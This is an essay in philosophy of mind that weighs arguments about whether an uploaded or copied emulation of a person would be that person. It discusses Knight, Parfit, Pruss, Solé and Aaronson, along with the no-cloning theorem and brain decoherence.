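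He also claims his theory can answer Hellie's question. In my first-person world, it is a fact that I am having my experiences and not somebody else's, but in the Oslo woman's world, it is equally a fact that she is having hers. This seems no more informative than the statement in Black's dialogue that $a$ is $a$, and it doesn't explain why I am at one perspective instead of the other.

### "I am this one" as a report of location

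Someone who rejects first-person realism needs another account of what the woman in Leeds learns from the voice. The simplest is that she learns her location. She had already read in the book that the woman in Leeds was running on a machine, and now she can think of that woman as "I".

A hiker can have a perfect map of a forest and still not know where she is on it. A signpost would tell her something she needs to know, even though the map leaves out no part of the forest. A delivery robot with no experiences could also store a perfect map and still need to find its own position before setting off. So this gap in information about one's own location can exist without consciousness, and it doesn't require the world to contain anything extra.

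List replies that restating the fact from the outside changes the subject. "I am in Leeds" is true from the Leeds woman's perspective, but that fact holds from everybody's perspective, so it doesn't tell the reader of the book whether *she* is in Leeds. He is right about that, but a deflationist can agree and say that the reader needs a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

List also thinks a perspective must be richer than a dot on a map. He cites Chalmers's point that someone who had never seen red wouldn't find out what it was like by learning her exact location. This is a good reason to think a purely physical description leaves out experience. But it doesn't help in Ada's case, because the book describes what both women feel and she knows what a headache is like, so only the dot is missing.

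In *When Is a Mind Me?*, Bensinger (2024) defends a bolder version of the deflationary view, on which there is no extra "me" apart from a brain state. He imagines a teleporter that destroys your body on Earth and builds an exact copy in a matching room on a space station. Until you open the door, your brain is in the same state whether or not the machine worked. He also thinks that if physicists discovered that the universe was destroyed and recreated millions of times a second, we would have no reason to mourn, because our lives would always have been like that.

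This argument assumes that whatever would make a future person be me must show up in that person's brain state. Black's spheres suggest otherwise, since there are two of them even though neither has a quality the other lacks. So the lack of a label in the brain doesn't prove that there is no further fact, but it does undermine the evidence many people would offer for one. Ada may feel certain that she is the original, but a conscious emulation of her would feel equally certain before anyone told her otherwise.

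### Particular atoms

Ada's brain constantly exchanges matter with her food, water and air. Some atoms stay for decades, including many in the DNA of her neurons, but most don't. If Ada survives these changes, she doesn't need to keep the same atoms, so we can't avoid these puzzles by saying that Ada is whoever has Ada's atoms. It would be very odd if her survival depended on the few that stay, because then replacing one carbon atom with another could end her life.

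Quantum mechanics makes the atoms look even less promising. Let $\psi(x_1,x_2)$ be the amplitude for finding one electron at $x_1$ and another at $x_2$. (For simplicity, this ignores the electrons' spin.) Exchanging two electrons changes at most the sign of the amplitude:

$$\psi(x_2,x_1)=-\psi(x_1,x_2), \quad\text{so}\quad |\psi(x_2,x_1)|^2=|\psi(x_1,x_2)|^2.$$

Suppose somebody claims to have swapped an electron in Ada's brain for one in the Leeds computer and left everything else as it was. By the Born rule, the probabilities are the same with and without the swap, so no measurement could reveal it. On the usual understanding, the two descriptions are of one physical state.

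The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* calls the view that such particles are not individuals the "Received View". It also describes an alternative, on which they are individuals that differ only in number, like Black's spheres. The physics is compatible with both views. *Identical Quantum Particles, Entanglement and Individuality* (2019) objects to the standard view that particles of one kind are completely indistinguishable, because this conflicts with what "particle" ordinarily means. Even if each electron has its own haecceity, Ada's identity could hardly depend on it, since she gains and loses electrons all the time.

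None of this shows that Ada and her emulation are the same person. Two large arrangements of matter can be in different places even if their electrons have no individual identities. Ada may also be a living organism, which stays the same organism while its matter changes. One reader of Bensinger's post objects to teleportation on this basis, arguing that the machine takes one organism apart and builds a duplicate. Gradual replacement preserves a continuous bodily process, whereas scanning Ada and starting a program does not. On this view, no emulation is Ada because of an ordinary biological fact about her body, not a further fact.

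### Whether a further fact could follow a copy

Suppose that the deflationary reply is wrong and there is a further fact about who Ada is. This fact would not necessarily tie her to one physical instance. By definition, no physical or psychological description determines a further fact, and that includes "has the same body" and "belongs to the same continuous process". So the further fact could in principle stay with Ada's body, move to the machine in Leeds, or pass to a stranger while she slept.

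A believer in haecceities might reply that a haecceity can't move from one thing to another. This is true, because whatever has the property of being Ada is Ada. If Ada is identical with her body, the machine in Leeds can't be Ada. But if she is instead a subject who has a body, she might get a new one and keep her haecceity, as people who believe in reincarnation suppose. We can't work out which kind of thing she is from the fact that a haecceity can't be transferred.

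To keep the further fact in one place, we would need a law connecting it to something physical. The law might require an unbroken bodily process, in which case Ada could not become an emulation, or only the right memories and organization, in which case she could. If it required a physical feature that nobody can copy, such as an unknown quantum state, the case against copying would depend mostly on physics rather than on the further fact. Asking the women wouldn't tell us which law was true, since they would give the same answers whichever of them was Ada.

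List also doesn't say what makes a later perspective the same as an earlier one, so his theory doesn't rule out Ada's perspective continuing in a machine. He mentions only that one could group first-person worlds by whether they centre on the same perspective, and that this grouping would amount to a criterion of personal identity.

With two machines, the further fact might be that Ada's perspective continues only in the Leeds run, even though the two runs begin exactly alike. Nothing about either machine would explain this, but someone who believes in further facts may accept it. Alternatively, her perspective might continue in both runs. The Leeds and Oslo perspectives would then both be the same as hers, and therefore the same as each other, even after the telephone rings in only one room. Zuboff accepts a conclusion of this kind, but Knight thinks it is a contradiction.

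## The argument that diverging copies make copying impossible

If Ada's perspective continued in both machines, she would hear a telephone in one and silence in the other. Knight tries to derive a contradiction from this, using three premises:

- Supervenience: some physical state $S_1$ is enough by itself to create a certain person's conscious state $C_1$.
- Identity: the person in $C_1$ lasts through time. If $S_1$ develops into $S_2$, and $S_2$ is enough to create $C_2$, then the person who was in $C_1$ is the person in $C_2$.
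- Copiability: a copy of $S_1$ can exist somewhere else in space or time without stopping the other copies from developing.

As he states them, the second and third premises depend on the first. If no physical state is enough to create one of Ada's conscious states, the laboratory has nothing to copy, and nothing could develop into her later states. So if the three premises can't all be true, either Identity or Copiability is false, whether or not Supervenience is true. Someone who believes that people last through time in this way would have to deny that anyone could copy their conscious states.

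### Two copies that cannot signal to each other

Light travels from Leeds to Oslo in about three thousandths of a second. To keep the two runs from affecting each other, let's move the Oslo machine to Mars, at a time when light takes 20 minutes to get there. The laboratory sends the program in advance, and both machines start at the same time by Earth's clocks and run for ten minutes. If we measure time in minutes and distance in light-minutes, then for any event in one run and any event in the other,

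$$(\Delta t)^2-(\Delta x)^2\le 10^2-20^2=-300.$$

In special relativity, a negative value means that no signal could travel between the two events, and that observers can disagree about which came first. For someone flying from Earth towards Mars at more than half the speed of light, the Mars run would end before the Leeds run began.

The runs go through the same states for five minutes, and then a telephone rings in the room on Mars. (In Knight's own example, a woman opens her eyes in two places in intergalactic space, facing opposite ways.) He considers three answers to the question of what Ada experiences next, and rejects them all:

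1. She experiences neither future. But the Mars machine would have been enough to make Ada hear the telephone if the Leeds machine had never run, and nothing in Leeds can reach Mars in time to change that.
2. She experiences both. But what she experiences in Leeds depends only on the Leeds machine, and what she experiences on Mars depends only on the Mars machine, so in neither place can she experience both.
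3. She experiences one and not the other. But nothing could settle which. It can't be whichever run came first, because observers disagree about that. Nature could instead favour the run that is closer to the original scan in spacetime, which all observers can agree on, but no signal could reach the other machine in time to stop Ada from existing there too.

Given the premises, the first and third steps are sound, but the third doesn't need relativity. If each machine is enough to produce an experience of Ada's, then she has an experience in each, and nothing has to select one machine over the other. The same would be true if the machines were in two sealed rooms in the same building. Knight accepts that he could have made the argument without special relativity, and says he uses it because it made things clearer to him.

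The second step is the weak one, because "Ada hears the telephone and hears silence" is ambiguous. It could mean that she has a single experience containing both, which would require a link between the machines and so conflict with the limit on signals. It could also mean that she has two separate experiences and is unaware of each while having the other, which doesn't conflict with that limit. On this reading, Ada hears a telephone on Mars and doesn't hear one in Leeds, which is no more contradictory than having a headache on Monday and not on Tuesday.

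To get a contradiction, Knight needs a further premise, such as that nobody can have two unconnected streams of experience at the same time. That sounds plausible, although Zuboff would reject it. But relativity makes the premise harder to state, because when the machines are this far apart, there is no fact about whether the two streams are happening at the same time.

### Runs on Monday and Tuesday

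Copies made one after another might cause more trouble. Suppose the laboratory runs the program in Leeds on Monday, when the telephone stays silent, then resets the machine and runs it again on Tuesday, when the telephone rings. Knight considers the same three answers and rules out "neither" for the same reason.

Knight argues against "both" differently this time. Ada begins each run in exactly the same conscious state, which includes a sense that it is happening now. If the two beginnings had felt like different times, they would have been different states, so Knight infers that they are simultaneous for Ada. If she experiences both futures, then what she experiences on Monday depends partly on what the machine does on Tuesday, so the future affects the past. He finds the same problem in "one or the other", because whether Ada is there on Monday would depend on whether the laboratory runs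 the program again on Tuesday. He thinks this can be avoided only if Ada has no experiences until nobody can ever run the program again. But then Copiability would be false, because by the time she had an experience, it would be too late to copy it.

The inference about "now" fails because two experiences can both feel present without happening at the same time, just as two letters written a year apart can both begin "I'm writing this today." Ada could experience the silence on Monday and the ringing on Tuesday with no memory of Monday, much as someone with severe amnesia might have the same conversation twice. In that case, nothing about her experience on Monday would depend on what happened on Tuesday.

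The case against "one or the other" isn't much better. Everybody agrees that Monday's run came first, so the rule could be that the first run is Ada and any later run is somebody else. Knight rejects this because, by Supervenience, Tuesday's run is enough to create Ada whatever happened on Monday. That's a fair point, but it means that the argument again depends on Supervenience and that backward causation adds nothing to it.

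### Dividing one person into two

We can reach a contradiction from these premises more quickly. By Identity, the women on Mars and in Leeds are both Ada, so they are the same woman. But by the end of the ten minutes they look like two women, one talking on the telephone and one rubbing her temples.

Philosophers call this the problem of fission, and they usually introduce it without copying. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, borrows an example from David Wiggins in which surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have your character and seem to remember your life. Parfit considers the same three possibilities. It is hard to believe that you don't survive, because people have survived the destruction of half their brains. If transplanting one half would save you, he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" And since the halves are exactly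 alike, nothing could make you one of the resulting people rather than the other.

That leaves surviving as both, which he doesn't think is absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and tries one with each half. In each stream he can see his other hand writing, but he isn't aware of doing the other calculation. Then he reunites his mind and remembers doing both. It seems natural to say that one person did both calculations, and if so, the further premise Knight needs is false.

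However, Parfit doesn't think this is a good description of a permanent division. The two people could live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognise each other if they met. If they fought a duel and one of them died, it would be unclear whether the death was a murder, a suicide or both.

His own solution is to stop using the language of identity for such cases. Let $aRb$ mean that $b$ continues $a$'s memories, character and intentions in the right way. Then

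$$a=b \text{ and } a=c \text{ imply } b=c, \quad\text{but}\quad aRb \text{ and } aRc \text{ do not.}$$

The women on Mars and in Leeds can therefore both continue Ada, although neither is strictly identical to her or to the other. Parfit thinks this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He says that someone who regards division as death confuses "nought with two". He is still willing to say that a later person *is* an earlier one when the continuity doesn't branch. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, agrees that a theory of this kind must include a condition against branching, but says the form of that condition is far from obvious.

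David Lewis offered another way to avoid the contradiction. *Delayed Fission and Personal Identity* (2013) explains that, for Lewis, there were two people all along, who overlapped until the division. On this view, two women shared a single headache until the telephone rang, and each has kept her own identity throughout. Knight rules this out with his principle that a conscious state can't belong to more than one person.

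The Identity premise also rules out Parfit's answer. It implies that the person in $C_1$ is the person in *every* state that develops from it, even when there are two. Parfit could accept the premise only if it were restricted to cases where only one person continues the person in $C_1$, and the restricted premise is consistent with copying. So it matters a great deal whether Knight can justify the premise without that restriction.

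### Whether there has to be a lasting subject

Knight argues that science depends on Identity. To find out how fast a ball falls, a scientist has to prepare an experiment, carry it out and analyse the data. If she couldn't expect to be the same person throughout, he says, she would have no reason to trust the result. He compares this to the physicist Sean Carroll's objection to cosmological models in which most observers are random fluctuations with false memories. Carroll objects that such models undermine the evidence that supports them.

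But the scientist needs reliable records, which don't have to be her own. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in about 1758, and other astronomers saw it come back after he had died. Memory could work in the same way. Parfit defines a quasi-memory as an apparent memory that depends, in the way memories normally do, on an experience somebody really had, though not necessarily the person remembering it. If Ada had weighed a sample just before her scan, the women in Leeds and on Mars could both rely on their quasi-memories of the result. Parfit accepts that we can learn about the world from such memories only if the observations follow fairly continuous paths through space and time, but a single division doesn't break that rule. And even if science did need a lasting scientist, Parfit's version of identity would be good enough, because no scientist has divided yet.

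Knight also says that everybody believes in Identity. Suppose a travel agent offers you a week in Tahiti for \$10,000. For \$6,000, an exact copy of you will go while you are under anaesthetic, and for \$2,000, a good but inexact copy will. Knight expects that you would ask what *you* would experience in each case. Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, adds a test for physicists who reject Identity because they accept the many-worlds interpretation. He suspects that even they would be nervous about a measurement with a 99% chance of causing intense pain.

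These examples show that we care about our own futures, which nobody disputes. Parfit, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, agrees that most of us believe in something like Knight's lasting subject, but thinks we are wrong. He imagines replacing some of your cells with exact duplicates. If 1% were replaced, the person who woke up would clearly be you, and if all of them were, you would seem to be gone. If there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether that person is you, then at some point replacing a few more cells would end your existence, and nobody could ever find out where that point is. He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some people start a club with the same name and rules. Once we know this, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it is the same club. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, argues that a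 guaranteed answer about ourselves would require a simple substance like a Cartesian ego, and that there are no such things.

The belief isn't universal either. Parfit quotes Buddhist texts that deny there is any lasting person behind our thoughts and actions. People don't divide in ordinary life, so we would probably have come to hold the belief even if it were false.

According to Knight, we confirm our belief in transtemporal identity thousands of times a day, for example when we decide to eat an apple and then aren't surprised to taste one. But if the laboratory had copied you between the decision and the first bite, the copy would also remember deciding and wouldn't be surprised by the taste. Knight himself says no experiment could show that transtemporal identity doesn't exist. If so, it's hard to see how eating an apple could be evidence that it does.

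Knight's last defence is that arguments like these are circular, because philosophers who reject lasting identity nearly always assume that brains can be copied, which his paper denies. But Parfit's main example doesn't assume this. In it, surgeons cut a brain in half, and a law of nature that prevented copying wouldn't obviously prevent that. Parfit concedes that some parts of the operation will probably never be possible. But he thinks that one stream of consciousness has divided in two in the epilepsy patients whom Zuboff discusses, although some people deny that the second stream is conscious. Identity might therefore be false even if copying is impossible.

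There's also a problem with the logic. Knight assumes Copiability for the sake of argument, to show that it conflicts with Identity. His critics can do the same, and say that *if* copying were possible, Ada would divide, without believing that copying is possible.

### If nobody lasts in the required sense

Knight thinks his conclusion holds even if he loses this dispute, and calls identity a "red herring". If Ada has no transtemporal identity, either because it is an illusion or because people can divide, then no later conscious state is *hers* in the required sense. Nothing the laboratory copies will produce another conscious state of hers, so the laboratory still can't upload her.

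This argument proves too much, because if nobody has a transtemporal identity, Ada's own brain won't produce another conscious state of hers tomorrow morning either. She would have no more reason to fear the upload than to fear going to bed. Parfit accepts this conclusion: "Ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica". If he is right, Ada could wake up in Leeds after the upload in the same sense that she wakes up from a nap.

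The fallback works against someone who promises more than that. If the laboratory claimed that a special fact about who Ada is would go with the program, the claim would be true only if such a fact existed, and the laboratory would also have to explain what happens to that fact when there are two programs. But few defenders of uploading need to claim this. They can say that the woman in Leeds will continue Ada's life as fully as Ada would have continued it herself.

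### Whether the copy feels nothing

Even if the argument worked, it might show only that the woman in Leeds isn't Ada, not that she has no headache. Knight has changed his position on whether it would also show that she has no headache.

Knight's first version of the argument, in *Killing Science Fiction* (2019), does not use relativity. He tries to prove a "Unique History Theorem", which says that, apart from very brief lags, only one stream of experience can lead from an earlier conscious state to a given later one. He imagines a gambler who, instead of waiting for the lottery draw, has somebody build the conscious state of having just watched his numbers come up. That state would have no history, unlike the state of a gambler who sat through the draw. Since Knight assumes that both would be the same person in the same state, he concludes that nobody could build such a state. But two things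 can be exactly alike and have different histories, as a banknote and a perfect forgery do.

He also argues from physics that a quantum measurement leaves a lasting correlation, so a physical state that follows one outcome can never become the same as a state that follows another. But the lasting trace doesn't have to be in the brain. If you see a letter flash on a screen and then completely forget it, the only trace left might be in light that has already gone out of the window. Knight replies that experience depends on much more than the brain. He says a carpenter who watches a digger level the ground couldn't have that particular experience unless several tons of earth had really moved. This is hard to accept, because a carpenter who hallucinated the digger could presumably have an experience that felt just the same.

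The 2020 version introduced the copies that can't signal to each other. It had only two premises, because Knight made Identity part of Supervenience. He concluded that nobody can copy a conscious state. Since anybody can copy a program, he also concluded that conscious computers are probably impossible. But he had defined a conscious state as one that belongs to a person with an identity. By that definition, a painful headache with no lasting owner isn't a conscious state. In 2025 he made Identity a separate premise and concluded that either computers can't be conscious or their consciousness lacks transtemporal identity.

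The second option is compatible with computationalism, because computationalists don't have to say whose experience a program produces. If the headache belongs to a woman in Leeds who isn't Ada, the laboratory still has a reason to switch the machine off. But computationalists can't hold all three of these claims: that the state of the program is enough to make someone Ada, that she remains Ada however the program develops, and that the laboratory can run the program twice. They could give up either of the first two and still hold that computers can be conscious.

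Knight also concludes more from the second option than his premises justify. He thinks that no conscious being on a computer could last through time, even a new one that had never been anybody else, because someone could always copy its program. But the contradiction arises only if copies are actually made and diverge. If the laboratory runs the program once, the woman in Leeds has only one future, and on Parfit's criterion she is the same person for all ten minutes, even though someone could have copied the program.

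### A brain that stops and starts again

A physical original might not be safe either. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that if your brain activity ever stops completely, you die, even if doctors restart the brain and nobody can detect any difference. His argument goes like this:

1. Your brain, $A$, produces your consciousness, $C$. An exact copy of it, $A'$, would produce a different consciousness, $C'$, even though no experiment could tell the two brains apart.
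2. Somebody makes an inactive copy of your brain, stops the activity in the original, and puts the copy in its place.
3. When the copy starts working, the person who wakes up has $C'$ and not $C$.
4. But since the two brains are physically identical, swapping them makes no difference that anybody could measure. So stopping and restarting your own brain is equivalent to swapping it for a copy.
5. So when your own brain restarts, the person who wakes up has $C'$ as well.

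This applies to biological brains as well as imaginary machines. Surgeons have cooled pigs to the point of clinical brain death and then revived them, with no detectable neurological damage in the survivors. Solé thinks that if doctors did this to you, somebody else would wake up with your memories.

The argument relies on two incompatible ideas. The first step requires that two indistinguishable brains can produce different consciousnesses, while the fourth requires that whatever is true of one such brain is true of the other. If the first idea is right, we can't infer anything about the restarted original from what happens to the copy. If the second is right, we could equally argue in reverse that restarting your own brain brings you back, that swapping it for a copy is equivalent, and that the copy therefore brings you back too. Solé gives no reason to prefer his conclusion to this one.

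Solé assumes that a copy would be somebody else, while Knight's Supervenience implies that it would be the same person, which creates the problem for Knight. Both agree that Ada can't move into a computer. But on Solé's view, some operations on her own body would also result in somebody else waking up, and he never suggests that this person would be unconscious.

### Copying two matching brains into one

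Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, argues against the idea that copying someone's memories and personality can transfer the person. His argument uses an imagined machine, the Combiner, and doesn't depend on divergence or relativity. The Combiner reads the brains of two people, A and B, one bit at a time, destroying them as it goes. For each pair of bits, it writes one bit to a third brain. If the two bits match, it writes that bit. If they differ, it writes A's bit on setting X or B's bit on setting Y.

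| Bit from A | Bit from B | Output with setting X | Output with setting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With setting X, the output is always A's bit, so a theory based on psychological continuity implies that A wakes up in the third brain, while with setting Y it implies that B does. Suppose that A and B are different people whose brains happen to be in exactly the same state. Only the first two rows ever come up, and the machine never checks its setting. The setting could be an X or a Y written on paper in a sealed envelope that nobody opens. Pruss thinks it absurd that what is in the envelope could determine who survives, so he concludes that the theory is false.

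One could reply that both people contribute to the result, so this is a case of fusion and neither is identical to the person who wakes up. Pruss answers that with setting X, changing A's brain would change the output, while changing B's wouldn't. B's brain does affect how the machine works, but it would also do so if the machine copied only A and drew its power from the electrical activity in B's brain, and nobody would say that B survived in that case. If the theorist insists that survival depends on what would have changed the output, Pruss offers a second case. A scanner compares each bit in A's brain with the corresponding bit in B's, and overwrites A's if they differ. They never differ, so A is only scanned. But if B's brain had been different, the final state of A's brain would have matched it, so the theory implies that A did not survive.

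This is the same sort of puzzle as Maudlin's idle machines, in which parts that do nothing seem to determine the result. Pruss isn't entirely convinced by his own argument, but it looks like a serious problem for anyone who thinks that psychological continuity settles a deep fact about who wakes up. Parfit can avoid it more easily because he doesn't think there has to be such a fact. We know everything the machine did, and whether to call the result A or B may be as empty a question as the one about the club. People who think that Ada is her brain or her body also avoid the problem, since on their view neither A nor B ever moves into the third brain, whatever the setting.

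Pruss also mentions a case closer to what a laboratory might do. Suppose a laboratory scans two people with identical brains, destroys the brains, and saves both scans on a hard drive. Because the files match, the software saves space by keeping only one, with a note that there were two. Pruss asks which restored person would be which original if the laboratory later restored two people from that file.

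## Whether physics prevents a brain's state from being copied

Pruss's software can merge two people into one file because a scan is ordinary data, which anybody can copy or merge. A living brain may hold something that no such data can capture. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics says that no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and Knight mentions this as one possible reason why nobody could copy a person. But the theorem also applies to the exact state of a cup of tea, so it matters to Ada only if something important about her depends on such a state.

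### Why no machine can copy an unknown state

Physicists write a quantum state as $|\psi\rangle$. The inner product of two states, $\langle\psi|\phi\rangle$, measures how much they overlap. Its size is 1 if they are the same state and 0 if some measurement could always tell them apart. If its size is between 0 and 1, no single measurement can reliably tell which of the two states a system is in. Physical processes in an isolated system preserve inner products, so they can't make two states easier or harder to tell apart.

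Suppose that a machine could copy any state onto a blank system, $|0\rangle$. For two states $|\psi\rangle$ and $|\phi\rangle$, it would do this:

$$|\psi\rangle|0\rangle\to|\psi\rangle|\psi\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad |\phi\rangle|0\rangle\to|\phi\rangle|\phi\rangle.$$

The inner product of the two starting points is $\langle\psi|\phi\rangle$, because the blank is the same in both. The inner product of the two results is $\langle\psi|\phi\rangle^2$. Since the process preserves inner products,

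$$\langle\psi|\phi\rangle=\langle\psi|\phi\rangle^2,$$

which is possible only if the inner product is 0 or 1. A horizontally polarized photon and a diagonally polarized one have an inner product of about 0.71, and the square of that is 0.5, so no machine can copy both.

The conclusion stays the same if the machine ends up in a different state in each case. The right-hand side then gains a third factor, the inner product of the machine's two final states. This factor's size is at most 1, so it cannot make the right-hand side larger.

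The theorem still allows some copying. If the laboratory knows a system's state, perhaps because it prepared the system, it can prepare as many more systems in that state as it likes. It can also copy an unknown state if the possible states are perfectly distinguishable from one another, as the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory are. The theorem therefore allows Ada's program to be copied from Leeds to Oslo, and at most prevents the laboratory from capturing everything about her brain when it scans her.

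Approximate copies are possible too. In 1996, the physicists Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described a machine that turns one unknown qubit, the quantum version of a bit, into two copies. Each copy has a 5/6 chance of passing a test for being in the original state, and no machine can do better for every possible qubit. If Ada's identity depended on 1,000 separate qubits and the laboratory copied each one this way, the chance that a whole copy would pass is

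$$(5/6)^{1000}\approx 10^{-79}.$$

Ada's own quantum state changes all the time, so an hour later even she wouldn't pass a test that required an exact match. A copy doesn't have to match her more closely than she matches her earlier self, unless somebody can explain why this particular kind of difference matters.

### Moving a state without copying it

Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place without anyone finding out what it is. To send a qubit from Leeds to Mars:

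1. Leeds and Mars each take one of a pair of entangled qubits, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that no description of either qubit alone can capture.
2. Leeds makes a joint measurement on the original qubit and its half of the pair. There are four possible results, none of which reveals anything about the original state, and the measurement removes that state from the original qubit.
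3. Leeds sends the result to Mars by radio, which takes two ordinary bits.
4. Mars performs one of four operations on its own qubit, depending on the message. That qubit is now in the state that the original had.

There are never two copies at once, and no matter travels to Mars, since the qubit was already there. A more recent result shows how to make any number of encrypted copies of an unknown qubit. Decrypting one copy uses up the key, so only one can ever yield the original state.

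A state that can't be copied may therefore still be transferable. If Ada's identity consisted of an unknown quantum state, she couldn't be in Leeds and Oslo at once, but she might be able to leave her brain and continue in a machine. The machine would have to hold that state, which a quantum computer might be able to do but an ordinary computer can't. A rule that Ada can never leave her original body would need a basis other than the impossibility of copying her.

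### Qubits from the early universe

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes how the theorem could matter for people. His essay is mostly about whether anyone could predict what a person will do.

Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough to prevent copying. Suppose that, for quantum reasons, a channel in one of Ada's neurons has a 30% chance of opening. The emulation could use a random number generator with the same probability. It wouldn't always do what Ada does, but it would be a correct model of her, and the two would differ only by chance. Aaronson is interested in uncertainty that nobody can express even as a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

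Aaronson calls a qubit that is uncertain in this way a freebit. If some earlier device had produced the qubit, someone could in principle have recorded the device's settings and worked out the state. A freebit must therefore have a history that goes back to the beginning of the universe without leaving any such record. A photon of the background radiation left over from that period might qualify. In his conjecture, freebits could affect Ada as follows:

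1. A freebit that has been undisturbed since the early universe reaches her brain.
2. It makes a tiny difference, perhaps to whether a sodium channel opens.
3. The difference grows until it affects whether a neuron fires, and eventually what she decides.
4. Her decision is an ordinary event that anyone can record, but the freebit's original state no longer exists.

Before step 2, a scanner would either disturb the freebit by measuring it or fail to record its state, so the laboratory couldn't be sure that its emulation would behave like Ada, even on average.

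Aaronson connects this to identity because he sees no practical way to distinguish a perfect predictor of Ada from a second Ada. If such predictors were possible, we would have to answer awkward questions. Should Ada travel to Mars by faxing a description of herself and having her body destroyed? If she wakes in a hospital room, knowing that a coin toss determined how many copies of her there are, how should she bet on the coin? If perfect copies are physically impossible, nobody will be in these situations.

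However, the copies don't need to be perfect to raise the questions. An emulation with Ada's memories that nearly always acted like her would claim to be Ada, and Ada would have just as much reason to wonder about the fax. Aaronson denies that freebits are anybody's "true essence". In his picture, they are an obstacle to copying people, but it doesn't follow that they make people who they are.

Aaronson also considers an objection involving a gerbil. Suppose an intelligent computer program occasionally consults a gerbil in a box, so that its decisions depend partly on the animal's unpredictable movements. If freebits in the gerbil's brain make the animal unpredictable, the program is unpredictable too, but this seems a poor reason to treat the program any differently. Aaronson replies that a random number generator could replace the gerbil and the program would work just as well. A brain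 may not divide so cleanly into a part that thinks and a part that supplies the noise.

He later used the term "clean digital abstraction layer" for what the program has and a brain may lack. This is a simplified description of a system that someone can obtain without destroying the system, that predicts its behavior very accurately, and that treats any quantum effects as random noise with known statistics. A Geiger counter has such a layer. We can't copy the counter exactly, but we can build another whose clicks have the same statistics, which is all we need from a copy. We don't know whether an animal's brain has such a layer. That depends on whether a scanner can get enough detail about things like ion channels without destroying the brain, which is a question for neuroscience as much as quantum physics.

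### Irreversible events and experience

*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson's 2014 talk, extends the idea from identity to consciousness. Decoherence occurs when information about a quantum system spreads into its surroundings, so that the system's alternative states stop interfering with one another. Aaronson suggests that a conscious system must produce irreversible decoherence as part of how it works, continually turning microscopic fluctuations into lasting records.

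An ordinary computer gives off heat, so it also constantly produces decoherence. But the heat doesn't affect Ada's program, which has a perfect digital abstraction layer. On this view, there is no headache in Leeds or Oslo. Aaronson also asks about a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors. He says there could be three consciousnesses, but only if the runs are tied to different decoherence events.

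This is a new answer to the counting question, but it's difficult to apply to runs that stay identical. If different fluctuations affected the runs in Leeds and Oslo, the runs would soon diverge. If the fluctuations made no difference to either run, it's hard to see why they should create a second headache. The rule is clearest for runs that have already diverged, and almost everyone agrees that the contents of those runs differ.

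Aaronson thinks his proposal would explain why you shouldn't agree to be killed while a copy of you is built on Mars from an email. The copy's exact physical state would have no direct causal link to yours, so you shouldn't expect your consciousness to move there. He doesn't object to quantum teleportation, which he considers equivalent to taking a spaceship, because your exact state does get to Mars. But the email is also a causal link. Aaronson needs to explain why you would survive if the link carried your quantum state but not if it carried your memories and character.

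In his 2013 essay, Aaronson also contrasts deleting an emulation with killing a person. If the laboratory deletes Ada's program but has a backup, it can restore exactly what it deleted, but nobody can do this for Ada if she is killed. In the talk, he suggests that someone who controlled a simulation completely could even run it backwards and "untorture" the simulated person.

The contrast explains why death's permanence is bad, which is part of what makes death bad, but it doesn't explain why pain is bad. If emulated Ada has a headache for ten minutes and the laboratory then restores a backup from before it began, those ten minutes still happened. Aaronson would presumably reply that a system we can rewind so completely never felt anything. But that reply relies on his proposal about decoherence, so the moral contrast can't be independent evidence for the proposal.

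One commenter on the talk asked whether a quantum computer would become conscious when a single photon escaped. Aaronson answered that one photon carries away too little information to matter, which suggests that the decoherence requirement comes in degrees. If decoherence has to be irreversible in principle, whether Ada is conscious today could depend on whether the universe brings the scattered records back together billions of years from now. Aaronson accepts this, and suggests that in our universe the records may escape for good because they travel outwards at the speed of light towards a horizon from which nothing returns.

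He is open about how speculative this is. He gives no argument that he finds convincing for the decoherence requirement, only a list of puzzles it would solve, and he says he defends it "less out of conviction in its truth" than because he thinks it deserves a hearing. In the essay's abstract, he says that he "unwisely" set out his thoughts. Much of the criticism he receives is therefore of a view he doesn't hold very firmly.

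### How long quantum states last in a brain

A familiar objection to quantum theories of the mind is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly collisions with nearby particles would destroy a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing, in which about a million sodium ions are in two places at once. He did the same for microtubules, the tiny tubes inside cells that Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff believe carry out quantum computations. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition in the microtubules, and calculated that the right kind would last much longer.

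| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing lasts (Tegmark) | about $10^{-20}$ |
| Superposition in a microtubule lasts (Tegmark) | about $10^{-13}$ |
| Superposition in a microtubule lasts (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski) | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| The same, if a surrounding gel shields the microtubule | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| Neurons fire and brain activity changes | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

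By Tegmark's figures, the superpositions disappear at least ten billion times faster than the brain could use them. They last long enough by the reply's figures, but only if the extra shielding works as hoped. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the spins of phosphorus nuclei could preserve superpositions much longer because they interact weakly with their surroundings, but nobody has shown that the brain uses them to think.

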